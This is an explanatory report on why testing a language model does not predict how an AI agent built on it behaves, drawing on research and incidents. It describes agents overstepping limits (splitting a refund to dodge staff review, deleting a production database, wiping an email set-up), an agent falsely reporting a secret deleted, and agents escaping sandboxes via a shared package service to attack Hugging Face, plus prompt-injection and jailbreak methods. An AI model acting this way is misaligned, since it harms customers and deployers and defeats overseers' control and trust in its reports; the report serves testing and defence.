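# Testing and releasing AI agents: what organisations must do when testing the model is not enough

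## What is an AI agent, and what does a test of its model cover?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps and can use software tools to act, for example by searching a database, sending an email, changing a file or making a payment. By itself, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) only takes in text and produces text, so an agent can act only through other software that people have connected to the model. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, mentions uses including customer queries, refunds, product recommendations and marketing campaigns.

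DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, counts an assistant that looks something up on the web as an agent only if it uses the result to plan and carry out the next step of a task. The regulators judged in March 2026 that most agents in use still took few steps and needed close supervision, and gave submitting an expense claim as an example.

The companies that train models usually test them at length for harmful content, bias, invented facts and security weaknesses, so an organisation that deploys an agent generally starts with a model that has already been tested. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), these tests mostly cover a prompt and the response to it. How useful they are to the organisation depends on what else is in the agent.

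### Model, harness, configuration

Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the shorthand "agent = model + harness" became popular in early 2026 through Trivedy's articles for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents.

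*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) divides programming agents into parts that most other agents also have. A loop gives the model the current state of the task, finds any tool call in its output, runs the tool and returns the result, repeating until the task counts as done. The tools are the actions available to the agent. Context management selects the text given to the model, which can take in only a limited amount at once. Memory carries information from one session to the next, and permissions set what the agent may do without a person's approval. Singapore's official framework also counts the instructions, which set out the agent's role and limits, as a separate component, according to the summary in Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. In the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber-security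 agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK list much the same parts: a model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) sets a requirement that is important for testing. Software counts as a harness only if at least one of its controls works whether or not the model follows its instructions. A payment system that rejects large payments would qualify as such a control, but a sentence in the instructions forbidding them would not. Macedo also warns that the word can cause confusion, because testers have long used "harness" for the software that runs their tests and scores the results. The agent's harness is separate from that software and operates during the task itself.

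What an agent can do depends on its harness as well as its model. ASD (2026) reported in a July note on harnesses that a good harness around middling models can match the best models at finding security flaws in software. That finding is about cyber security and may not fully apply to simpler work. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* gives a more general reason to expect the harness to matter, which is that developers now train their leading models with particular harnesses. Moving the same model to another harness therefore creates, to some degree, a different agent. This makes the *configuration* the useful unit for testing, meaning one particular combination of model version, harness, instructions, tools, data sources, memory and permissions.

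### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to £50. It handles 2,000 cases a week, so at one refund per case it could pay out at most £100,000 a week.

Three organisations helped create this agent. The *developer* trained the model. The *supplier* combined the model with a harness to make a customer-service product, which it sells. The retailer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority. The retailer wrote its refund policy into the agent's instructions, connected the agent to its order database and payment system, and set the agent's permissions. A deployer can also build its own agent.

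A customer writes that her £32 kettle arrived cracked. The harness assembles a block of text from the retailer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from any earlier contact, and her message. From this, the model produces a short piece of text, in a fixed format, that requests a look-up of her order. This text has no effect outside the model until the harness recognises the format and queries the database. The harness then adds the answer to the block of text: one kettle, £32, delivered six days ago. The model runs again on the longer text and requests a refund of £32. The harness checks the amount against the £50 limit, passes the request to the payment system and adds the receipt to the text. The model runs a third time and writes a message to the customer, which the harness sends.

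The *trajectory* is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes it from the *outcome*, the state of things when the run ends. An agent can finish by telling you that your flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. The agent's final message is only more text from the model, so the retailer would have to check its payment records to learn whether the kettle's buyer got her £32.

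### Judging a reply and judging a run

In a *model-level test*, testers send inputs to the model alone and assess its replies. For the refund agent, they might write 500 customer messages, including angry, confused and dishonest ones, and check whether each reply is polite, accurate and in line with the policy. In an *agent-level test*, testers run a whole configuration and also assess the actions it takes, such as whether the agent opened the right order and paid the right sum exactly once.

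Suppose another customer wants her money back for a £180 coffee machine. The retailer's instructions send every case above £50 to a member of staff, who makes sure that the machine has come back. The agent handles it like this instead:

| Step | What the agent does | The step judged alone | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | Right customer, right order | £0 |
| 2 | Refunds £45 and tells the customer so | Polite, true, under the limit | £45 |
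| 3 | Refunds £45 and tells the customer so | Polite, true, under the limit | £90 |
| 4 | Refunds £45 and tells the customer so | Polite, true, under the limit | £135 |
| 5 | Refunds £45 and confirms that she now has the full price | Polite, true, under the limit | £180 |

A reviewer who read any one of these messages on its own would see no problem with it. But the retailer has paid £180 without the check, and the customer still has the coffee machine.

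A tester who has only the model can partly reproduce this failure by giving the model the text of the case up to the second refund and looking at what it produces next. But someone has to think of testing that moment beforehand. The test also leaves out the real order database and payment system, with their delays and odd error messages.

Even a test that runs the whole agent can miss a fault. Anthropic sketches a test in which a support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. A second model scores the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. Ordinary code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. But the sketch doesn't limit the number of refunds, so an agent that made four payments of £45 could pass. Anthropic offers the sketch as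 an illustration rather than a finished test, and anyone building on it would need to add a simple check on the total refunded per order.

One successful run also proves little, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task from one run to the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If the retailer's agent handled 2,000 cases a week and got 99% of them right, it would still get 20 wrong every week.

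Model-level tests are still useful, because an agent inherits its model's weaknesses and it is cheaper to find them early. Ghosh and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, argue that two kinds of risk remain after these tests: risks that arise only in an agent's workflow, such as when it chains several tools together, and weaknesses of the model that testing it in isolation missed. Both companies sell into this market. The coffee machine example makes their argument plausible, but it is invented and cannot show how large the remaining risks are. Measuring them requires experiments that score the same models both alone and within an agent.

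### An attacker, a mistake, or an agent that oversteps

Ghosh and colleagues sort harm from agents into misuse, system error and misalignment. If the retailer's agent issues four £45 refunds on one order, an attacker may have steered it (misuse), something may have gone wrong by accident (system error), or the agent may have exceeded its instructions (misalignment).

A customer sends the refund agent a receipt with a line of pale grey text at the bottom, which says that the manager has approved this return and that it should be paid in parts of £45. If the agent complies, this is *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an order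 to approve the application in a CV. This works because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C doubts that anyone will ever close this hole completely, and he points out that the damage depends on the attached tools, since in the worst case an attacker can do whatever direct access to those tools would allow. A model without tools that falls for the grey text writes a foolish reply, while one with a payment tool sends the money. The old security rule of *least privilege* limits such damage by giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Under this rule, the refund agent can see one customer's orders while her case is open, but not the whole customer database.

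A refund can also go wrong without an attack. Suppose an agent is refunding a £45 toaster through a slow payment system. The system pays the refund but reports a timeout, so the model requests the same refund again, and the same thing happens twice more. No instruction forbade a second try.

The coffee machine case is an example of overstepping. The agent was instructed to refer large refunds to a member of staff, but it split the sum to stay under the limit. Overstepping is hard to tell from honest error, and I think this is unavoidable for anyone reading a trajectory afterwards.

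Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an agent that cancels a doctor's appointment when a user asks it to plan the day efficiently. The agent may have misread the request or taken it too far. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result, which the passenger might consider ingenuity and the airline might consider overreach.

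It is useful to separate the causes because different tests reveal them. To find the toaster problem, a tester makes the payment system fail on purpose. To find the splitting, a tester runs ordinary cases priced just above £50. Finding the grey text problem takes *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The same remedy may still work for all of them. A limit of £50 per order, in the payment system's own code, would have stopped each version after the first payment.

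Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated counting rule. The choice of rule can change the figure greatly. Suppose the retailer's testers pursue ten goals, such as getting a refund without an order or another customer's address, and make 20 attempts at each. Eight attempts succeed, spread over four of the goals. The attack success rate is then 4% by attempts and 40% by goals. A real attacker can also keep trying. If each try has an independent 4% chance of success, 20 tries give a 56% chance of at least one success.

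The retailer can build such a figure into a *release gate*, which is a condition set in advance that an agent must meet before it gets more users, access or autonomy. For example, the retailer might require that, before the agent handles real money, no order receives more than £50 in 1,000 test runs.

### Legal duty, official advice and prudence

Whether the retailer has to do any of this depends on what "has to" means. It may refer to a legal duty. The CMA's guidance states that under UK consumer law a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent, so the retailer cannot send an aggrieved customer to the supplier.

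In the same guidance, the CMA tells businesses to have a person actively check the agent's decisions. This reads as official advice on how to meet the duty, although it is worded like an order. The difference between advice and legal requirement is not always clear, because the CMA adds that a business may break the law if it fails to take appropriate steps to train its agent, and it counts testing as part of training.

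The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses different words for legal requirements and advice. In its *Must, should, could*, "must" refers to legislation or binding case law. "Should" refers to what the ICO expects unless there is a good reason to do otherwise, and an organisation that takes another route needs to be able to show that it also complies with the law. "Could" refers to an option. Some official publications are not advice at all. The four regulators behind the DRCF paper, for example, state that it does not indicate policy.

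The ICO's scheme does not include prudence, which here means what a sensible organisation would do on the evidence, whether or not any authority has asked for it. The retailer may find no statute that requires it to run each refund test many times instead of once, but the gap between 75% and 42% is a good reason to do so.

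## Does a model's test result predict how the agent will behave?

Suppose the retailer's supplier can show that a model refused nearly every harmful request in its developer's tests. The retailer wants to know whether the refund agent will be about as careful.

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, both alone and as part of an agent. Their second paper, also called *Mind the Gap* and also from September 2025, added Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers work at University College London and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. They conclude that model-level tests "systematically" underestimate the risks of deployment.

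The two papers show that a model can behave very differently in an agent's situation than it does alone. They give much weaker evidence that the agent is consistently more dangerous, and other researchers have found it more dangerous in some comparisons and less dangerous in others.

### A sales assistant in 29 actions

The agent in the experiment helps an online shop owner analyse sales. It consists of six agents in a hierarchy. One talks to the user. Another, the manager, writes the final report and supervises four specialists, who deal with revenue, products, strategy and orders. Between them, the agents can run Python code, search the web and search a knowledge base, and they have short-term and long-term memory.

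The team gave the assistant four requests in a row, designed to use every agent, tool and memory, and logged the whole run. AgentSeer, a tool the team built, then split the log into *actions*. An action is a single call to the model, together with all the text the model received at that point, such as instructions, earlier messages and tool results. The run came to 29 actions with GPT-OSS-20B and 27 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. AgentSeer gives testers a list of precise situations in which to try attacks, but it doesn't detect attacks itself.

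The goals came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. Wicaksono and colleagues drew 50 at random, put them to each model as plain requests, and kept only those the model refused, which left 38 for GPT-OSS-20B and 44 for Gemini. Then they attacked each model on its own. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a prompt meant to get round the refusal and revised it based on the reply, for up to four rounds per goal. GPT-4o-mini also scored the replies for harmfulness, and only the top score, 10, counted as a success.

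Under attack, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 15 of the 38 goals it had first refused (39%), and Gemini with 22 of 44 (50%). Wicaksono and colleagues note that Gemini refused more goals at the outset but was more vulnerable under attack. Most of that difference comes from leaving out the goals each model failed to refuse at first, which were 12 of the original 50 for GPT-OSS-20B and six for Gemini. If these count as failures too, the totals are 27 and 28 out of 50, which is almost a tie. The team ran GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, which saves computing time and may weaken refusals, so the model might do better at other settings.

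### What happened to attacks that had worked on the model

The team next took the 15 prompts that had worked on GPT-OSS-20B when it was tested alone and added each one to the recorded text of every action. They presented the prompts as user messages, as the model's own earlier output or, where the action involved a tool, as the tool's result. In some trials they also put bridging text before the prompt to link it to the agent's task. They did the same for Gemini, using the prompts that had worked on it.

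| Form of the attack | Average success, GPT-OSS-20B | Average success, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 57% | 28% |
| User's message after a bridging text | 40% | 53% |
| Model's own earlier output | 42% | 12% |
| Tool result | 40% | 0% |

The 57% cannot be compared directly with the 39% that GPT-OSS-20B scored alone, because the 39% is a share of all 38 goals and the 57% covers only prompts that had already worked on the model. Those prompts lost 43% of their successes when moved into the agent's contexts. Across all 38 goals, they would succeed about 22% of the time at an average action. In this part of the experiment, the model-level test therefore overstated how well the attacks would do in the agent.

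Even the drop from 100% to 57% may have little to do with the agent, because a model's output varies and a prompt that worked once can fail the next time. When the team reused prompts that had succeeded in the agent's contexts, the success rate in the identical context fell by 50–80% on average. At one action it fell from 67% to 20% when each prompt got a single new try, and it recovered somewhat when each got three or five. Neither paper reports sending the 15 original prompts to GPT-OSS-20B alone a second time, so some or all of the drop could be ordinary variation.

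The rates also differed widely between actions, from 13% to 87% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0% to 68% for Gemini. Some of this variation is also due to chance. With 15 prompts per action and an average of 57%, chance alone would produce 29 rates ranging from roughly 30% to a little over 80%. A rate of 13%, meaning only two of the 15 prompts worked, is too low to be explained by chance. So the same model, given the same prompts, seems easier to attack at some points of a task than at others. The length of the text at that point, between 2,000 and 5,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), made no visible difference.

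### Are there weaknesses that only the agent has?

The best-known claim of the two papers is that some vulnerabilities are "agentic-only", meaning that they appear only when the model works inside an agent. To look for them, Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 of the 23 goals that the attack had failed to achieve against GPT-OSS-20B alone. They reran the attack for five rounds at each of the 29 actions, this time letting the attacking model read the agent's whole context. The attack now succeeded, on average, 46% of the time at actions that involved tool calls and 37% at the others. For Gemini, the rates were 24% and 15%.

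The papers describe these gaps as 24% and 60% higher success with tools, which are relative increases. The absolute gap is nine percentage points for each model, and Gemini's success rate with tools is still well below GPT-OSS-20B's rate without them.

A weakness counts as agent-only if the model alone doesn't have it, but the only evidence that it doesn't is one failed attack of four rounds. Against the agent, the attacker had up to 145 rounds for each goal (five at each of 29 actions). If each round had a 3% chance of success, with or without the agent, the attacker would succeed about 11% of the time in four rounds and about 99% of the time in 145. The weakness would then very probably look agent-only, even though the agent had contributed nothing to it.

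This objection applies to whether a goal was achieved *somewhere* in the agent. It applies less to the rates of 46% and 37%, because these are averages per action and each action got only five rounds, which is not many more than four.

The way the team chose these goals also affects the averages. It chose them because attacks on them had failed once, and some of those attacks may have failed by bad luck. If all 38 goals were equally hard and every round had the same independent chance of success, a 39% success rate over four rounds would mean about 12% per round. Five new rounds against the model alone would then succeed on about 47% of the goals where attacks had just failed, which is about the same as the 46% average at tool actions. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 58%, far above the 24% and 15% measured in the agent's contexts.

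These are extreme cases. Real goals differ in difficulty, and those that an attack fails to achieve are probably harder, so repeating it on the model would achieve fewer than 47% or 58% of them. Neither paper reports repeating the model-level attack on the failed goals, so readers cannot know how many fewer, or tell which goals need an agent and which just needed another try. The claim may still be true. A fair test would give the model alone the same number of rounds and repeat both attacks several times.

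The team inserted attacks into recorded contexts, took the model's next output and had GPT-4o-mini rate how harmful the text was. The sales assistant did not continue from that output, so the experiment does not show whether it would have run harmful code or sent anything to anyone. The "agentic-level" attacks are therefore closer to model-level tests with long, agent-like inputs than to agent-level tests. Some of the insertions also assume a powerful attacker. An outsider can type a message or plant text on a web page that a tool will fetch, but can rarely write something that the harness will present as the model's own earlier output.

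A plainer fault is that the papers' ranking of tools seems to mislabel one of them. Wicaksono and colleagues rank handing work from one agent to another highest, at 67%, followed by running code at 51%, with "knowledge retrieval" lowest at 27%. But the tool behind the 27% is named "transfer_to_order_analyst_agent_node", which describes a hand-over to the order analyst. If the name is right, hand-overs are both highest and lowest in the ranking. The two-model paper keeps the label and treats hand-overs as the riskiest kind of tool in general. Its figures for Gemini are 35% for hand-overs, 30% for code and 25% for knowledge-base queries, which are close together for so small an experiment. The ranking is too weak a basis for deciding which tools to restrict.

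In a later version of the two-model paper, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues used the action-by-action results to rewrite the agent's prompts automatically. On GPT-OSS-20B, the average success rate of the transferred attack prompts fell from 45.3% to 8.2%, and that of the round-by-round attacks fell from 43.0% to 8.0%. The benefit carried over in part to Gemini, where the success rate of transferred attack prompts fell from 16.7% to 6.4%. The model itself did not change, so a score for the model alone could not have predicted the agent's results both before and after the rewrite. A retailer would also want to know whether the new prompts interfered with the agent's ordinary work.

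### The same request in chat and in a browser

Asking a model and an agent for the same harmful thing, without any trick, is a cleaner way to compare them. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this with models from 2024 in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. They wrote a chat version and a browser version of 100 harmful tasks. The chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version would ask the agent to write the email to a named address. The agent worked in a real browser, mostly on imitation websites that the team had built to avoid harming anyone.

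OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 tasks in chat and 74 as a browser agent. GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, showed a similarly wide gap, attempting 67 as an agent. The other six models changed far less. Kumar and colleagues found the smallest loss of refusals in agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1, which attempted 11 and 10 tasks. The size of the gap therefore depended heavily on the model, even among models that refused most of the tasks in chat.

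The figures count attempts rather than completed harm. GPT-4o judged the attempts, with some errors in both directions that the team considered too small to matter. Turning a chat request into a browser task also meant adding details such as a recipient. These are limitations, but a jump from 12 to 74 is probably too large for any one of them to explain.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to find out which part of the agent causes the change. They started with GPT-4o alone and added the parts of a web agent step by step, running ten harmful requests three times each at each step. The model alone refused clearly in all 30 runs. When the harness repeated the user's goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a model's input), clear refusals fell to 93%. When the model also had to choose its actions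 one at a time, they fell to 73%. Adding a record of past actions and web pages completed the agent, and clear refusals fell to 53%. The complete agent carried out the harmful request in a third of its runs.

With 30 runs, each accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the first of those steps is a difference of only two runs. The evidence for the overall drop is stronger. Chiang and colleagues also tried the agent on real websites instead of imitations. Clear refusals fell further, to 10%, but the share of runs that completed the harm dropped from 33% to about 3%, or one run in 30, because the agent struggled with real pages. The imitation sites therefore overstated both how often the agent would refuse and how often it would complete the harm. A more capable agent might not struggle with real pages, so that difficulty is not a reliable safeguard.

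Coding agents show a similar rise. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Saha and colleagues found that wrapping a model in a coding agent made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

### Newer comparisons go both ways

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide the best material for checking both directions, although they stress only one. They wrote 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools, and tested them on five open models (which anyone can download). They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected patient data or lacked a required approval.

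Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that nevertheless led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. It ranges from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. By construction, this measure can only reveal cases in which the model did worse with tools, because it leaves out every request that the model had failed to refuse in chat. But their published rates also allow a reader to work out the opposite cases:

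| Model | Refused in chat (of 384) | Unsafe call with tools (of 384) | Refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools | Not refused in chat, but no unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 209 | 150 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 111 | 67 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 136 | 48 | 129 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 66 | 32 | 107 |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 43 | 25 | 110 |

Every model responded safely to some requests in chat but unsafely with tools, and did the reverse on others. Overall, the chat test made Qwen and Llama look safer than they were with tools, and made the other three models look less safe. Gemma, for example, failed to refuse 141 requests in chat but made an unsafe call on only 66 with tools.

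The chat test was also a poor guide to choosing between the models. Qwen refused more often in chat than Command R did, yet it made nearly five times as many unsafe calls. Across the five models, the ranking by chat refusals was almost unrelated to the ranking by unsafe calls, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

The last column of the table overstates how well the models behaved. A run without an unsafe call may still contain harmful text, and often the model didn't use a tool at all. Command R made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also made calls on only 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A deployer who wants a useful agent would probably push it to use its tools more, and might then find that its good record came from not using them.

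Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts along with the tools. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the others name specific ones, so the team cannot tell how much of the difference comes from having tools and how much from being told to use them. The harness was minimal, with no memory or planning, and nothing executed the tool calls.

### Words and actions in the same run

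In *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to the other papers with nearly the same name), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked whether the text an agent produces matches what it does in the same run, rather than comparing a chat test with an agent test. They tested six leading models of February 2026. The agents worked with simulated tools in six regulated fields, and most of the requests were attempts to talk them into a forbidden action, such as pulling patient records.

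Models often refused a request in their final text but made a forbidden tool call in the same run. The worst case was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under instructions that encouraged it to use its tools. Its final text refused the request in 266 runs, and 211 of those (79%) also contained a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same instructions, the share was 7%. When the instructions stressed safety, the six models together still produced 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs.

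Some of these cases have an innocent explanation. The experiment scored the agent's final text, written after all the tool calls had finished, so an agent might have looked something up, seen that it was confidential, and then declined to pass it on. The scoring rules already forbade the look-up, because the tool's description marked the data as sensitive, but many people would judge this less harshly than an agent that refuses and acts at the same time. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports this second behaviour in an experiment with open models, where 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same output.

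Cartagena and Teixeira also found that much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time, and Claude's lead mostly disappeared. As with Command R, a refusal rate or even an unsafe-call rate can make a model that does little look safer than it is.

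For the retailer, this is one more reason to check the payment records as well as the refund agent's messages.

### Why a refusal might not carry over

Kumar and colleagues suspect that safety training consists largely of short conversations, which differ from an agent's long, cluttered inputs. They ruled out input length and tool access as explanations on their own. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before a chat request made little difference to refusals for any model except Gemini 1.5, and giving the models tools without the rest of the browser agent barely changed refusals either. Chiang and colleagues similarly found that describing the available actions had no effect unless the user's goal was also in the system prompt.

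*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent paper, gives tools a larger role. It reports that a model with a tool retains much of its information about whether a request is harmful, but applies a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appears as soon as the tool is present, before anyone tells the model to use it. The studies used different models and setups, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a tester cannot assume that one particular component is the cause.

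Gupta and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in chat in each of their five models. In four of the five, the pattern was weaker when the model had tools, and in all five, a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. So the habit of refusing in chat only partly influences a model's actions.

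*Before Retrieval Begins* describes an experiment that trained models to refuse 80 harmful requests in plain text, with no tools in the training material. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled legitimate requests. The training had bad effects on other models, two of which stopped calling the tool even when they should have. This was only a small pilot, but it suggests that a developer's work on chat safety can also make an agent safer, and that someone has to check in each case whether it did.

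### The same model in a different harness

These results suggest that the same model should score differently in agents with different harnesses. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested agents against planted instructions. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in a harness called OpenClaw and 48.6% of the time in another called Nanobot, so a single score for the model could not be right for both.

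The choice of model made a bigger difference in that experiment than the choice of harness. In OpenClaw, 55.0% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figures for GPT-5.1 work out at 75%. A deployer would therefore also be wrong to look only at the harness.

*HarnessRisk* (2026) reports the widest range of attack success rates, from 12.6% to 80.9% across 14 combinations of three harnesses and six models. Some combinations recognised the risk in more than 90% of runs but still carried out a substantial share of the attacks, so a test that asks a model whether something looks dangerous may be falsely reassuring. The range reflects differences between models as well as harnesses, so it does not isolate the effect of the harness.

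A few sentences of instructions can change an agent's behaviour by more than the 8.6 points that separate OpenClaw and Nanobot. Cartagena and Teixeira changed only a short passage in the system prompt, keeping the tools and requests the same. The share of runs without a forbidden call changed by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, it was 16% when the passage encouraged tool use and 73% when it stressed safety. DeepSeek V3.2 behaved more safely when told to use its tools freely, apparently because it then used them less. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a passage on safety cut the share of chat refusals that ended in unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The deployer often writes these instructions, and a developer who tests the model beforehand cannot know what they will be.

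### In which direction do model tests err?

There is fairly good evidence that model-level tests can mispredict an agent's behaviour in both directions. Several independent experiments between 2024 and 2026, with commercial and open models, found that models that refuse in chat often act when they have tools. There is less evidence that agents can behave more safely than model-level tests suggest. Three of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text* made fewer unsafe calls than their chat results would suggest, partly because they were inactive. Prompts that had succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini when the models were tested alone often failed in the sales assistant's contexts, perhaps partly by chance.

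The stronger claim, that model-level tests *systematically* underestimate risk, requires them to err in the same direction for most models and agents. They mostly did so for plain harmful requests to browser agents built on models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the extreme case. The claim does not hold for tool-using models in general in the data of Gupta and colleagues. The experiments of Wicaksono and colleagues cannot establish it, because they never gave the model alone a second attempt. The retailer therefore cannot add a standard safety margin to a chat refusal rate, because no one knows how large the margin should be or, for a given model, even whether the rate should be adjusted up or down.

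In one sense, the claim is right regardless of these success rates. All these experiments concern someone who tries to make a model do harm, through a request or through planted text. None of them covers accidents and oversteps such as the retailer's repeated toaster refunds and the split payment for the coffee machine. A test that only judges replies doesn't measure the risk of such failures at all. Evidence of how often they happen in practice has to come from real deployments and trials, including cases such as those in "Agents of Chaos", where researchers gave agents real tools and watched what went wrong.

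## What has gone wrong when agents were put to work?

Early in 2026, a laboratory led from Northeastern University in the United States gave six AI agents their own email accounts, chat access and virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers from the laboratory and its collaborators then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

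The agents ran in OpenClaw, a harness that *ClawSafety* also tested. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it, but other people could email or chat with it. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. This is more access than a retailer should give a refund agent, so the experiment shows what can happen near the upper limit of access.

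### Eleven failures in a laboratory

Most of the attacks took no technical skill. One researcher claimed to be short of time, and an agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email. The agent that gave out the 124 emails recognised in one conversation that someone was impersonating its owner, but believed the same person in a new private chat, where it had no record of the first attempt. It then deleted its own memory and instructions at his request.

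Other failures look more like accidents. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they were still doing so nine days later. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would never stop by themselves, then reported that the set-up was complete.

In another case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After some urging, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox at the email provider, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Shapira and colleagues later say the agent deleted the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the damage. The false report matters more for testing than the damage does, because anyone who read only the agent's message would have believed it.

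A case study can prove that a weakness exists but not how common it is, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents' eleven failures and five successes therefore don't amount to a failure rate of 11 in 16. The successes also prove little. For example, two agents rejected a message claiming that someone had hijacked their owner's accounts, but they checked the claim by sending a question to one of the supposedly hijacked accounts.

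The team looked for failures that arise when a model has tools, memory and several people to deal with, but it didn't put the same requests to the models alone. It did make one comparison by accident, between the two Claude agents, which had the same model, harness and owner. When a researcher asked each to move a file, one complied and the other refused. The difference could be due to chance or to the agents' different memories, but not to the choice of model.

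OpenClaw was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to start most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to remove some of the failures. They are less hopeful about prompt injection, and like David C, they trace it to the way models read text.

### A programming agent deletes a company's database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. A single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted both the database and the backups kept with it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*,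 months of customer data disappeared.

In a public warning afterwards, Crane blamed both the agent and Railway. He has a point about Railway. The agent made the destructive call, but only because it had access to live data, and the damage was so great because one call could delete the backups too. An agent with access only to a test copy of the database could not have caused this loss, whatever its model produced.

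Crane also says the agent confessed in writing, but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software to decide which safeguards they need. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a *flag*. Most of the problems came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, in a sealed-off virtual computer called a *sandbox*. But the sandboxes shared a service that agents could use to install software packages.

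OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned this shared service into a message board and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents declined to join, while others joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably out of bounds.

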